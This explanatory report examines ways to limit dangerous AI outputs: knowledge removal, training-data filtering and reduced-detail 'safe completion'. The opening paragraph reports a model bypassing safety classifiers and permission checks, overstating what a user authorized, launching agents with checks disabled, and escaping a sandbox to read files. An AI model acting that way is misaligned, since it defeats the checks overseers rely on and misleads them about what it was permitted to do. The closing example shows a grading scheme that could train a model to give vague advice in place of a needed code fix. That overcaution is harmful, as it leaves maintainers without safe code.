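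While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model bypassed safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. This behavior was aimed at completing the user's task and occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored, which could still mean almost 100 cases per million responses. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident.

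### Removing knowledge and limiting detail

Companies can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data or train the model to forget it. If this works, it closes all three routes for facts the user can't supply, because the model doesn't have them to reveal whole, as hints or in pieces.

Removing knowledge from a model is best suited to harms that depend on specific, uncommon knowledge, such as certain laboratory methods. It also deprives researchers who need the same knowledge for medicine, and vetting can't help them unless the company also keeps a model that has it. Removal fails if the user pastes in the missing information, or if the model finds it online or works it out from what it still knows.

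Filtering training data is poorly suited to software flaws because the user supplies the program that contains the flaw. In Anthropic's test on open-source programs, Mythos 5.1 received no clues about particular flaws and still found one in most trials. Even if a company removed every published description of a flaw from the training data, the model could still find it by reading the code. Removing the model's ability to find flaws would also make it worse at repairing code.

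OpenAI's safe-completion training, described by Yuan and colleagues, teaches the model to give less detail when an answer could be dangerous, without removing the model's knowledge. This can make refused information harder to infer, because the user has less to work from. Experts who need the missing detail don't get it, although a general answer is usually more useful to them than a refusal. The method can still fail if a user combines several partial answers that are each acceptable.

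Limiting detail works badly for a narrow repair, because leaving out the necessary change leaves the program unsafe. The reward formula multiplies helpfulness by safety. Suppose general advice about checking text lengths scores 0.3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.3. A complete repair scores 1 for helpfulness, so its reward equals its safety score. Training will favor the repair unless the grader scores its safety below 0.3, in which case the model learns to give the program's maintainer general advice instead of working code.
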